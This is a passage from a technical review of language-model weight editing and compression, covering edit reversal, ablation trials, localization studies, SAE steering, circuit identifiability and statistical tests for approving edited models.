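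The result is more useful as evidence that the edited model still contained most of the old answers, since one fixed mask can't contain the answers to 1,700 unseen questions. The mask also worked on 77% of GPT-2 XL edits involving kinds of facts absent from the mask's training, such as a new relation between a person and a place. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts by adding a strong signal that later attention layers pick up. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed 35 times as much as normal to the new answer. The conclusion fits the mathematics of ROME, which adds one component to one matrix and leaves every other layer unchanged.

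### Undoing some edits and keeping others

Deleting the largest components removes all edits, including useful ones. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to remove only chosen edits. They also start from the largest components of the edited matrix, but they keep each component and multiply every entry of its two vectors by a trainable gate between 0 and 1. They then rescale each vector to its original length.

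Training the gates doesn't require the original model. For the chosen facts, the gates are trained to match the output of a model with all the largest components removed, as in the method of Youssef and colleagues. A second loss penalizes changes at every token except the subject's last token, where factual edits mainly act. Training never uses the edits that should stay.

Jiang and colleagues edited 100 facts in each model and then reversed 50. As a simple alternative, they used AlphaEdit to edit the same 50 facts back to the target output. In the table, "Reversed" is the share of those 50 facts for which the next token matched the original model's, and "Kept" is the share of the other 50 for which it still matched the edited model's. ZsRE is a second dataset of factual questions.

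| Dataset and editing method | Model | Matched before reversal | Reversed: gates | Reversed: editing back | Kept: gates | Kept: editing back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, ROME | GPT-2 XL | 21% | 96% | 85% | 74% | 85% |
| CounterFact, ROME | Mistral 7B | 31% | 84% | 81% | 90% | 94% |
| CounterFact, ROME | Llama 3 8B | 28% | 76% | 76% | 84% | 91% |
| CounterFact, MEMIT | Llama 3 8B | 21% | 59% | 59% | 55% | 77% |
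| ZsRE, ROME | GPT-2 XL | 6% | 97% | 99% | 77% | 47% |
| ZsRE, ROME | Mistral 7B | 39% | 95% | 97% | 93% | 77% |
| ZsRE, ROME | Llama 3 8B | 3% | 73% | 61% | 87% | 86% |
| ZsRE, MEMIT | Llama 3 8B | 3% | 47% | 38% | 49% | 47% |

The third column is above zero because the tests use reworded questions, and some edits had never worked on those. In Mistral with CounterFact, for example, the gates raised the share of matching answers from 31% to 84%, so they account for only 53 percentage points of the final 84%.

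Neither using gates nor editing the facts back is clearly better. On ZsRE, the gates preserved more of the other edits, by a wide margin in GPT-2 XL and Mistral. On CounterFact, editing the facts back preserved more, and in GPT-2 XL the gates lost about a quarter of the edits that should have stayed. When Jiang and colleagues reversed only one fact, editing it back usually disturbed the other edits less than the gates did.

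Part of an edit can also remain after reversal when the model is given the exact prompts used for editing. On reworded CounterFact questions, the gates reduced the average KL divergence between the edited and unedited Mistral from 2.17 to 0.10. On the exact editing prompts, the divergence fell from 7.21 to 1.42, which is still considerable. Testing only reworded questions would have overstated how completely the gates reversed the edit.

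The method also requires knowing which facts to reverse, so mistakes in detecting edits carry over into the reversal. The gates also reproduce the errors of their target. For MEMIT edits in Llama, removing all the largest components restored only about 60% of the old answers, and the gates could hardly do better.

Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Youssef and colleagues found that reversing edits had much effect on general ability. Both report that reversed models did about as well as edited ones on six language tasks. That comparison can't show whether the reversed models regained any ability that the edits had damaged.

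### What this means for edits guided by features

All three reversal studies deal with factual edits, so applying their results to feature-guided compression is an inference. The reversal methods work mainly because a factual edit adds a large, concentrated signal to a matrix that is otherwise intact, so removing the signal uncovers what was there before. Pruning and rounding instead discard information across many matrices, and deleting more components or weights can't restore it.

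Merging is closer to factual editing because it adds something, but a task vector usually spreads its changes over many layers, and each change may be small compared with the matrix that contains it. AlphaEdit's changes stand out less than ROME's, and reversing them meant deleting hundreds or thousands of components. Task vectors would probably be at least as hard to reverse, but no one in these studies tried.

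An investigator could identify the direction a projection removed, but could not undo the projection using the edited matrix alone. To find the direction, the investigator would search for one along which the edited matrix has no output. In the toy layer, the two rows after projection are (0.32, −0.064) and (−0.24, 0.048), and adding 0.6 times the first to 0.8 times the second gives zero. The removed direction is therefore d = (0.6, 0.8), but the discarded numbers (0.8, 0.14), which are needed to restore the original weights, appear nowhere in the matrix. If a dictionary contained a similar direction, the investigator might also learn what kind of feature an engineer had removed.

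For the engineer compressing Gemma 2 2B, restoring the original model is easier and more reliable than any of these methods. Keeping a copy takes little storage and is an obvious part of any approval procedure. Without that copy, the engineer may be able to recover only part of the old behaviour, though removed knowledge can sometimes return after later changes to the weights.

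## Does a trial on activations predict what the weight edit will do?

An engineer can test a feature by suppressing it while the model runs, before changing any weights. How well this trial predicts the effect of a permanent edit depends on the kind of edit. A trial can reproduce the deletion of an attention head exactly, apart from rounding, but it is a poor guide to pruning individual weights, quantization or merging. A successful trial is also weak evidence about where in the model a behaviour is located, because researchers have obtained the same effect by editing randomly chosen places.

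### How to run the trial

Suppose the engineer wants a model to lose its knowledge of recipes, and one feature fires on recipes. The engineer picks the feature using one set of texts and keeps another set for testing. During the trial, the next layer receives

x′ = x − α f_j(x) d_j

instead of x. Here f_j(x) is the feature's strength on the current token, d_j is its direction, and α sets the strength of the intervention. At α = 0 nothing changes, at α = 1 the feature is off, and higher values push the activation past zero along d_j.

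At several values of α, the engineer measures how well the model predicts recipes and how far its predictions on other text move from the original model's, for example by KL divergence. The feature is a good candidate if some value of α greatly changes how well the model predicts recipes but barely changes its predictions on other text. The engineer should use some of the test texts to choose that value and report results on the rest.

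The engineer then repeats the trial with several random directions, since a single one may be unusual. Each repeat subtracts α f_j(x) r on the same tokens, where r is a random vector of length 1. This moves the activation by the same distance as before, so any difference in the result comes from the direction.

A random control needs to change the activations about as much as the targeted edit does. In a 2026 experiment on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a researcher switched off the 50 features most associated with repeated words. The model's accuracy at completing a repeated word pair fell by 10.1 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for 50 random features. But only 100 of the SAE's 16,384 features were active on each token, so a random set of 50 would contain about 0.3 active features on average, and switching it off removed almost nothing. Random directions of equal size would have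 been a harder test.

### Carrying the reconstruction error along

Some implementations encode the activation, set one feature to zero, decode the result and pass it on. This replaces x with x̂ − f_j d_j, which removes the feature but also discards everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. To avoid this, the engineer computes the error e = x − x̂ before the intervention and adds it back afterwards:

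(x̂ − f_j d_j) + e = x − f_j d_j

In the toy example from the first section, x is (1, 2) and x̂ is (1.32, 1.76). Only feature 3 is active, so switching off feature 1 should do nothing. If the error is added back, the next layer receives (1, 2), as it should. Otherwise it receives (1.32, 1.76), and the engineer might attribute the resulting change to feature 1.

The SAE's error can easily be larger than the feature. The SAE in the repeated-word experiment left about 15% of the variance unexplained, so its error was typically √0.15 = 39% as long as the activation's deviation from its mean. If 100 equally strong, orthogonal features made up the other 85%, each would be 9% as long as that deviation. This probably affected the importance test by Borobia and colleagues.

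### Zero ablation and mean ablation

Researchers run similar trials on whole components, such as attention heads. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output. The researcher in the repeated-word experiment used both to find which head in layer 12 drives a feature that fires when a word appears a second time.

| Head | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
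|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation suggests that head 3 drives the feature, but mean-ablating head 3 or any of the other heads tested does not lower the feature's activation. These results come from one layer of one model, but the two methods disagree too much to ignore.

A head's output o is the sum of its average μ and its deviation from that average, o − μ. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. If a head adds 3 to a feature's score on every token, zero ablation lowers the score by 3 and mean ablation leaves it unchanged. The feature depends on this constant amount, but the head carries no information about repeated words. Head 3 may work like this. Zero ablation can also make later layers react unpredictably if the head almost never outputs zero.

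Mean ablation instead assumes that the average is a neutral value, which can also be wrong. A head that writes +1 inside single quotation marks and −1 inside double ones has an average of 0, which it may never produce. The average also depends on the text used to compute it. In the repeated-word experiment, that text was the test prompts, all of which ended in a repeated word. If a head wrote the same "seen before" signal at the end of every prompt, and the average covered only those positions, mean ablation would leave the signal in place. An average over ordinary text would avoid this.

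Unnatural values usually damage the model. Damage counts as evidence that a component matters, so these values can make an unimportant component seem important, as may have happened with head 3. For the same reason, they make a test of whether a component can be ignored harder to pass.

Zero ablation is the right trial for an engineer who plans to delete a head, because deletion also sets the head's output to zero on every token. If mean ablation does much less harm, the engineer can delete the head and add its average output as a fixed bias.

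### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, provided the first strong evidence against the natural assumption that a model should be edited where it stores the thing to be changed. They used causal tracing, the method that guided the choice of layers for ROME and MEMIT, to locate each of 652 facts that the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J completes correctly.

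Causal tracing adds noise to the embeddings of a fact's subject until the model loses the answer, then copies activations from an undisturbed run back into a few layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

In one example, noise cut the probability that the model places the Space Needle in Seattle from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a group of layers raised that probability to 0.462, the group's effect would be 0.5.

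Hase and colleagues then edited the facts with ROME at nine different layers. Edits generally did not work better where the tracing effect was larger. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

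Those percentages are less decisive than they look, because ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last. The difference between the last layer and the others probably accounts for most of the variance, leaving little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact, which is closest to what our engineer wants. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The results were similar when they located facts by zeroing activations, and in GPT-2 XL.

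Hase et al. suggest that many layers can store a given fact, so an edit in one layer can override what another has stored. Causal tracing was still of some use, because it pointed to MLPs at the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

Later researchers disagree about how far the result extends. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) calls the value of localization for editing contested, and notes that some methods find the right place in controlled settings where researchers already know it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that the localization method matters, and reports that edits are more robust when they target the components where the model first retrieves a fact. After edits elsewhere, other prompt formats may still retrieve the fact, and relearning may repair the original mechanism. These findings are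 compatible with the results of Hase and colleagues, who measured whether an edit worked immediately, not whether it survived further training.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared tracing with editing in models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. Both methods worked best at the last token of the subject. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced layers but did not match them exactly, so they chose layers by trying them.

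Park and Jo's edits also succeeded much less often on longer answers than on one-token answers, a failure that a trial on the next token alone would miss. They had optimized each edit for the state in which the whole answer is still hidden, but the model also passes through states in which part of the answer is visible. Including those states in the optimization restored much of the lost performance. An engineer should therefore run a trial on complete generated answers as well as on the next token.

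### Edits at random heads

A trial may succeed at the chosen location because it would have succeeded almost anywhere. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found such a case in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. Following earlier work, they picked the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, and shifted those heads' outputs in the direction of true answers at runtime. This made the model's answers more truthful. In this first test, random sets of 16 heads did much worse (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which suggested that the choice of heads mattered.

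Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads instead of using the simple difference between true and false answers. With trained edits, the selected heads did about as well as fine-tuning all the heads, but random sets were often just as good. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five each matched the full fine-tuning, and none of those five separated true from false answers well.

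The first comparison had favoured the selected heads because the methods for choosing and editing heads used the same activations, so a head with a poor signal also got a poor edit. A random control is therefore fair only if it gets the same amount of optimization as the candidate, including any tuning of α or training of a direction.

The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may hold some information about truth. But being able to change a behaviour by intervening in one place is little evidence that the model produces the behaviour there. An engineer who deleted the 16 selected heads to remove the model's knowledge of what is true might leave most of it intact.

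### Do interpretable features work better?

An engineer browsing a dictionary will tend to pick features with clear labels. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025) examined whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering the output towards a concept. They trained 90 SAEs on three models with 2 to 9 billion weights, using five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity.

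To score interpretability, a language model described each feature and then predicted which texts would activate it. Steering added the feature's direction to the original activation, which kept the SAE's error in place. A language model then gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an output rated 2, 2 and 0 scored 0.

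Interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298 across SAEs, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the more interpretable features also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, but slightly negative and not significant among those with 520 or more. Because each score is an average over one SAE's features, the result doesn't directly show whether the more interpretable of two features in the same SAE is the better choice.

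Wang and colleagues also tried choosing features by their effect. They amplified one feature at a time and measured the change in the average log-probability of the model's top next tokens. Keeping the features with the largest changes raised steering scores by 52.5% compared with the best earlier selection method. Among these features, the correlation between steering score and interpretability fell to about zero. Choosing features by a quick runtime test seems better than choosing them by their labels. But these tests amplified features, and suppressing one may do little if the model can produce the same concept in other ways.

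SAE features also compare poorly with simpler methods. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering and concept detection on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts for each of four layers. Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, the best methods included the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it. SAEs did worse than the difference in means on both tasks.

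The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs, since the concepts were the automatic labels of SAE features. If a label is wrong, the SAE loses points for not matching it, while the other methods learn the labelled concept from 144 examples. Wu and colleagues also used those examples to select the SAE feature, but still concluded that SAEs were not competitive. The later 52.5% improvement is relative to another way of choosing SAE features, so it doesn't show that SAEs have caught up with prompting.

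Prompting can't make a model smaller or remove anything from its weights, so it can't replace the engineer's edit. The difference in means is more relevant because it gives a direction that, like a feature's direction, the engineer can suppress at runtime and project out of a matrix. If it does as well in the trial as the SAE feature, the engineer doesn't need the SAE.

### Several circuits can pass the same test

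An engineer may want to keep or remove a whole circuit instead of a single feature. A circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if it still produces the behaviour when researchers disable everything else, and necessary if the behaviour disappears when they disable the circuit. Sufficiency alone doesn't show that removing a circuit will remove the behaviour. If two neurons each compute the right answer, a circuit containing either one is sufficient, but deleting that neuron leaves the behaviour intact.

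To measure this kind of ambiguity, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits that each reproduced the function perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent logic-gate interpretations, for a total of about 45,500. Researchers call this a failure of identifiability, because more than one explanation passes the test.

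The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. It fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, which gives some reason to hope that large models with many tasks are less ambiguous. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone still contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are all toy networks and that language models might differ.

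Keeping any one of the 85 circuits preserves XOR on the tested inputs, but the circuits may behave differently on other inputs. A runtime trial on the tested inputs can't distinguish them.

### Small circuits in weight-sparse models

Circuits may be easier to identify in a model that has few connections to begin with. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained OpenAI language models with most weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. The models learned Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark.

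For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below a target while every other part of the model was fixed at its average value over the training text. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Performance collapsed when the researchers ablated the circuit and left the rest running, so the circuit was necessary. This rules out an independent backup that takes over when the circuit is missing, but the model may still have other circuits that share some of its parts.

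The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. In a nested-list task, Gao and colleagues found that the model measures nesting depth by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the signal, and the complete model did fail on long nested lists. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for a circuit than another ablation on the original task.

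Even a clean circuit may include components that the model uses for other behaviours. The two neurons and the attention channels in the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Deleting these components could therefore affect behaviours that depend on the other 32.

The ablation tests could also have been stricter. Gao and colleagues note that a circuit should still work when an irrelevant part is set to any value it takes on training text, not only its average, but they found this much harder to achieve. They argue that using an unnatural average is more likely to make a circuit look worse than better. This is reasonable for the sufficiency test, where damage counts against the circuit.

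The largest obstacle is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also have not kept them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They connected a sparse model to an ordinary one and used it to steer the ordinary model's choice of quotation mark, but they call this result preliminary. An engineer working with Gemma 2 2B can't assume that its circuits are as small or as separate as those in a sparse model.

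### Which edits can a runtime trial replace?

Some weight edits have an exact runtime equivalent. Wang and Veitch use one such identity to connect fine-tuning with steering. If an edit adds the product of a column vector b and a row vector aᵀ to a matrix W, then

(W + b aᵀ) x_in = W x_in + (aᵀx_in) b

The left side is the edited matrix. The right side leaves W unchanged and adds b to its output, with a strength that depends on the input. ROME edits have this form, as does projecting out a direction d, with b = −d and a = Wᵀd.

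| Planned weight edit | Matching runtime trial | Can the trial replace a test of the edited weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Project a direction out of one matrix | Remove the output's whole component along it on every token | Yes, apart from rounding |
| ROME edit, or another update of the form b aᵀ | Add (aᵀx_in) b to the output | Yes, apart from rounding |
| Delete heads or neurons | Zero ablation of all of them together, on every token | Yes |
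| Fine-tune the model to suppress a feature | Switch the feature off when it is active | No, it tests only the intended effect |
| Prune individual weights, quantize or merge | None that is simpler than running the edited model | No |

To predict what a weight edit will do, a trial on activations has to make the same change as the edit. Switching a feature off when it fires doesn't test a projection. Removing components one at a time also doesn't predict the effect of removing them together, as Mishra found for neurons.

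A trial on activations is not a useful shortcut for pruning, quantization or merging, because they change many directions in many layers at once. An update b aᵀ to a square matrix with 2,304 rows takes 4,608 numbers to describe, while the matrix itself has 5.3 million. Rounding all the weights disturbs the output in nearly every direction, and the next layer applies its own rounded weights to the disturbed input. To simulate this at runtime, the engineer would have to compute ΔW x_in for every matrix, which takes at least as much computation as running the edited model.

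A feature trial can still help an engineer choose what to protect. If suppressing a feature ruins a task the product needs, the engineer has a reason to avoid weight changes that disturb that feature. But to find out what a pruned, quantized or merged model does, the engineer has to make the change on a copy and test the copy.

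## Which tests should a candidate edit pass before it is applied?

Before applying an edit, an engineer should compare the edited copy with the untouched original on data that wasn't used to choose or tune the edit. Equal accuracy isn't enough, because an edit that turns 40 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and 40 others from wrong to right leaves accuracy the same but changes 8% of the outcomes. Finding no statistically significant harm isn't enough either, because a small test easily misses real harm.

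The engineer should set a limit on acceptable harm beforehand and show that the edit stays below it. This seems to be rare. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None gave a numerical limit set in advance, and none came with the per-question results needed to check the claim.

### A controller that accepts or restores

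*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, August 2026) automates this kind of decision. The method trains a model until a small circuit can produce a given behaviour. The circuit is made of connections between components. GPT-2 Small has 2,041 such connections and Qwen3 4B has 43,993. To cut a connection, the method gives the receiving component an activation from an altered prompt that has a different correct answer.

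In each round, an attribution method ranks the remaining connections, and a program called the controller cuts the lowest-ranked 30%. A LoRA adapter then trains to match the original model's predictions through the connections that are left. The controller accepts the result only if it meets two conditions:

- accuracy on the behaviour is at most 5 percentage points below the baseline, both for the circuit alone and for the adapted model with every connection open;
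- the adapted model's perplexity on a separate set of 320 prompts is at most 5% above the original's.

Otherwise, it restores the last accepted state and tries a cut half as large, down to 5% of the connections.

To allow for sampling error, the controller compares the accuracy limit with a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound computed on 2,000 held-out examples. At a measured accuracy of 95%, this bound is about 0.8 points lower. The baseline stays fixed because if the controller compared each round with the previous one, ten rounds that each lost one point would all pass.

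Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours, including subject–verb agreement and repeating a word pair, on eight models with up to 4 billion weights. Three random seeds for each of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour made 96 runs. The final circuits had between 3 and 1,976 connections. In 30 of the 32 combinations, they were smaller than the circuits from the main training-free method, by a factor of 8.1 on average.

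The controller also kept a large circuit instead of accepting a damaged one when the ranking was bad. When Senthil Kumar reversed the ranking, so that the most important connections came up for removal first, it accepted no cuts. With a random ranking, it returned circuits about 50 times larger than usual.

On 1,000 examples the controller never used, 91 of the 96 circuits met the 5-point limit and the other five narrowly missed it. The controller had made a median of 32 decisions per run on the same validation examples, so a few circuits probably passed validation partly by luck.

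### What the controller doesn't check

The median KL divergence between the final circuits and the original models was 0.215, slightly more than that between an 80–20 split and a 50–50 split. The circuits still chose the same answer as the original models on a median of 96.5% of test examples. The adapter's training reduces KL divergence, but the acceptance rule sets no limit on it.

The rule also failed to detect that the models had become worse at predicting general text. With every connection open, the adapted models had a median perplexity 9% higher than the originals on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and 74% higher in the worst case. Their accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, fell by 5 to 7 points. If the 5% limit had applied to WikiText-2, more than half of the 32 combinations would have failed.

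The choice of the 320 prompts may explain this. Half of them come from training data and imitate two of the four target behaviours, and only 80 contain general prose or history. An adapter could do well on these prompts while getting worse at ordinary text.

*Circuit Condensation* doesn't make models smaller, because the original weights stay in place and the adapter adds more. An engineer compressing Gemma 2 2B could reuse the acceptance rule but would need a broader sample of text for the second condition.

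### Perplexity, accuracy and changed answers

In a perplexity score, gains on some tokens can offset losses on others, as Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues point out in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024). For example, if the original model gives two correct tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the edited model gives them 0.25 and 1, perplexity is 2 for both models, even though the first token has become half as likely.

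Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. Dutta and colleagues counted "flips", answers that changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Across seven benchmarks, their quantized models stayed within about 2 percentage points of the original accuracy, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Losses and gains nearly balance because a model's wrong answers tend to be closer calls, so they change more often. In one 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 13.2% of the originally wrong answers changed, some of them to right answers, compared with 5.0% of the originally right ones.

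Those models date from 2023, but Singh found the same pattern in a larger collection of public results, which includes models with up to 405 billion weights. Across 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, a median of 12% of outcomes changed, while accuracy changed by a median of 2.2 points. Accuracy was the same in 145 comparisons, but individual outcomes changed in 128 of these. In one extreme case with 198 questions, 34 answers became wrong and 34 became right.

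A model's answers can change without the model getting worse. When Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026, *When LLMs get significantly worse*) ran Llama 3.1 8B twice with identical settings, 1.3% of outcomes changed. Different hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%, because rounding errors depend on the order of the calculations. One 8-bit version changed 8.7% of outcomes with no measurable loss of accuracy. Another, which stored attention data at 8 bits, changed 9.0% and lost 0.8 points of accuracy.

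An engineer therefore needs to know how many answers change when nobody edits the model. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the flips above this background rate. Flip counts also leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would have raised the totals of Dutta and colleagues by roughly 20% to 40%.

### From KL divergence to changed tokens

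KL divergence doesn't let gains offset losses, but it is hard to convert into a number of changed decisions. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared it with total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

For a change from 80–20 to an even split, this is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

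Across 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models, the share of positions where the most likely token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation. When the KL divergence was small, this share was roughly proportional to the square root of the average KL, but the factor ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 depending on the model and the text. An average KL of 0.04 could therefore mean that anywhere from 2.6% to 11% of top tokens changed.

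The difference comes largely from averaging before taking the square root. If each of 100 tokens has a KL of 0.01, the average KL is 0.01 and the average square root is 0.1. If one token has a KL of 1 and the other 99 have a KL of 0, the average KL is still 0.01, but the average square root is 0.01. The first case would have about ten times as many changed tokens.

An engineer comparing several edits of one model on the same text can use either KL or total variation. Total variation is safer for comparing published results on different models or texts. In Almeida Felicio's comparisons of that kind, KL ranked the wrong compressor as closer to its original in 11% of cases, and total variation did so in 1%. But both models received the same preceding text at every position, so neither measure shows how one changed token alters the rest of an answer.

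### Features and targeted behaviours

An average over features can hide failures in a few of them. Gupte and colleagues note that an SAE could have a reconstruction score of 0.99 while 5% of its features behave incorrectly. Measuring each feature separately avoids this problem, but it can miss rare features and anything the SAE did not capture.

Behaviours that users depend on need their own test questions. If 1% of a benchmark concerns drug doses and an edit ruins half of those answers, overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. The tests should also include neighbouring topics, rephrased prompts and questions that need complete written answers. For a deletion, they should be repeated after brief fine-tuning. In the experiments described earlier, each of these checks exposed a problem that a simpler test had missed.

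### A paired test

Suppose an edited model answers 1,000 questions and has 60 losses (right answers that became wrong) and 40 gains (wrong answers that became right). Its accuracy has fallen by 2 percentage points. The other 900 outcomes didn't change, so they don't help show which model is better. If the edit were harmless on balance, each of the 100 changed outcomes would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The chance of 60 or more losses would then be 0.028, the same as the chance of at least 60 heads in 100 fair coin tosses.

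Kübler and colleagues recommend this calculation, a one-sided version of McNemar's test. A two-sided version, which also tests for improvement, gives a p-value of 0.057. Only the one-sided result is below the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the engineer needs to choose the test before seeing the data.

With N questions, b losses and c gains, the standard error of the accuracy change is

SE = √( (b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)² ) / √N

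In the example, this is √(0.1 − 0.0004)/√1000, or 1.0 point. If the engineer treated the two models' scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the standard error would be about 2.1 points (assuming 70% accuracy before the edit), and the 2-point loss would look like noise. Lei and colleagues used the unpaired formula for their merging experiments, although both models answered the same problems. Their z-scores therefore probably understate the evidence for a difference.

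To combine several benchmarks, Kübler and colleagues run three tests. One pools all the questions, another uses the benchmark with the clearest drop, and the third combines the separate p-values. They raise an alarm if any of the three is significant. This catches both widespread and concentrated damage, but the false alarm rate can be up to three times the nominal rate.

### No significant harm and little harm

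An engineer uses a non-inferiority test to check whether the data rule out a loss as large as a set margin. The engineer adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured loss to get an upper 95% bound, and the edit passes if this bound is below the margin. The table shows the results of both kinds of test on invented data, with a margin of 3 points.

| Questions | Losses | Gains | Measured loss | One-sided p-value for harm | Upper bound on loss | Within 3 points? |
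|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12 | 8 | 2.0 points | 0.25 | 5.7 points | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0.54 | 1.5 points | Yes |
| 1,000 | 60 | 40 | 2.0 points | 0.028 | 3.6 points | Not shown |
| 10,000 | 550 | 450 | 1.0 point | 0.0009 | 1.5 points | Yes |

With 200 questions, the measured harm is not statistically significant, but the true loss could be more than 5 points. With 10,000 questions, the harm is almost certainly real but small enough to accept. An engineer who required only "no significant difference" would approve the edit tested on 200 questions and reject the one tested on 10,000.

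The number of questions needed depends on the share of outcomes that change, p, and on the margin, m. Singh gives

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p / m²

for an 80% chance of passing when the edit does no harm on average. If 10% of outcomes change, a margin of 2 points requires about 1,550 questions and a margin of 1 point requires about 6,200. If the true loss is 1 point, a 2-point margin also requires about 6,200, because only 1 point of room remains.

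Singh presents the formula as one for equivalence, which requires the change to stay within the margin in both directions. The 80% figure is correct for the one-sided test described here, but the same number of questions gives only a 60% chance of passing an equivalence test. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 39% more questions than Singh's published sample sizes.

Most public evaluations are inconclusive even at the smaller sizes. With a margin of 2 points, 69% of the older comparisons in Singh's collection and 78% of the newer ones showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin on 542 programming tasks. A 4-bit model with 3 billion weights passed easily, but the 4-bit models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights narrowly failed, both with an adjusted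 p-value of 0.051.

### When an engineer tries many candidates

Suppose an engineer tests 30 edits that all do exactly as much harm as the margin allows, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The tests usually share the same questions, which lowers this figure, but it stays above 5%.

The simplest correction divides the cutoff by the number of candidates, so with 30 candidates each p-value must be below 0.05/30 = 0.0017. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29, and so on, stopping at the first failure. With three candidates and p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, all three pass under Holm's method, but only the first passes under the simple correction.

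These corrections belong on tests used to approve an edit. Applying them to a test that detects harm would make it less sensitive, so harmful edits would pass more easily. No correction is needed when an edit must pass several non-inferiority tests, because each extra test makes approval harder. But if a harmless edit has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five, so each test needs enough questions to make a harmless edit very likely to pass.

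The engineer can avoid the correction by using one set of questions to choose a single candidate and another set to test it once. Lei and colleagues tried many configurations and could have done this by holding back some of the benchmark problems.

Random variation also affects comparisons between methods. Singh compared two common ways of quantizing a model to 4 bits, both of which use a small sample of text to set the rounding. Drawing a different sample from the same source changed which method scored higher in five of eight comparisons. An engineer should repeat any close comparison with several samples.

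### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

A crosscoder can in principle reveal a feature that exists only in the edited model, which a frozen SAE can't do because its dictionary has no entry for that feature. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on the activations of both models together. It gives each feature one strength per token but two directions, one for each model. If a feature's direction has near-zero length in the edited model, the edit seems to have removed that feature.

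Gupte and colleagues regard crosscoders as the right tool for understanding a specific change, but note that each pair of models needs a new one. Checking thirty candidate edits this way would require thirty crosscoders, so it makes sense to train one only for the final candidate or to investigate a failed test.

Crosscoders can also report differences that don't exist. In the original design, the sparsity penalty for a feature is λ times its strength times the sum of the lengths of its two directions. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 and its direction has a true length of 0.3 in the edited model. If the crosscoder gives it a length r, the contribution to the loss is

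(0.3 − r)² + λr

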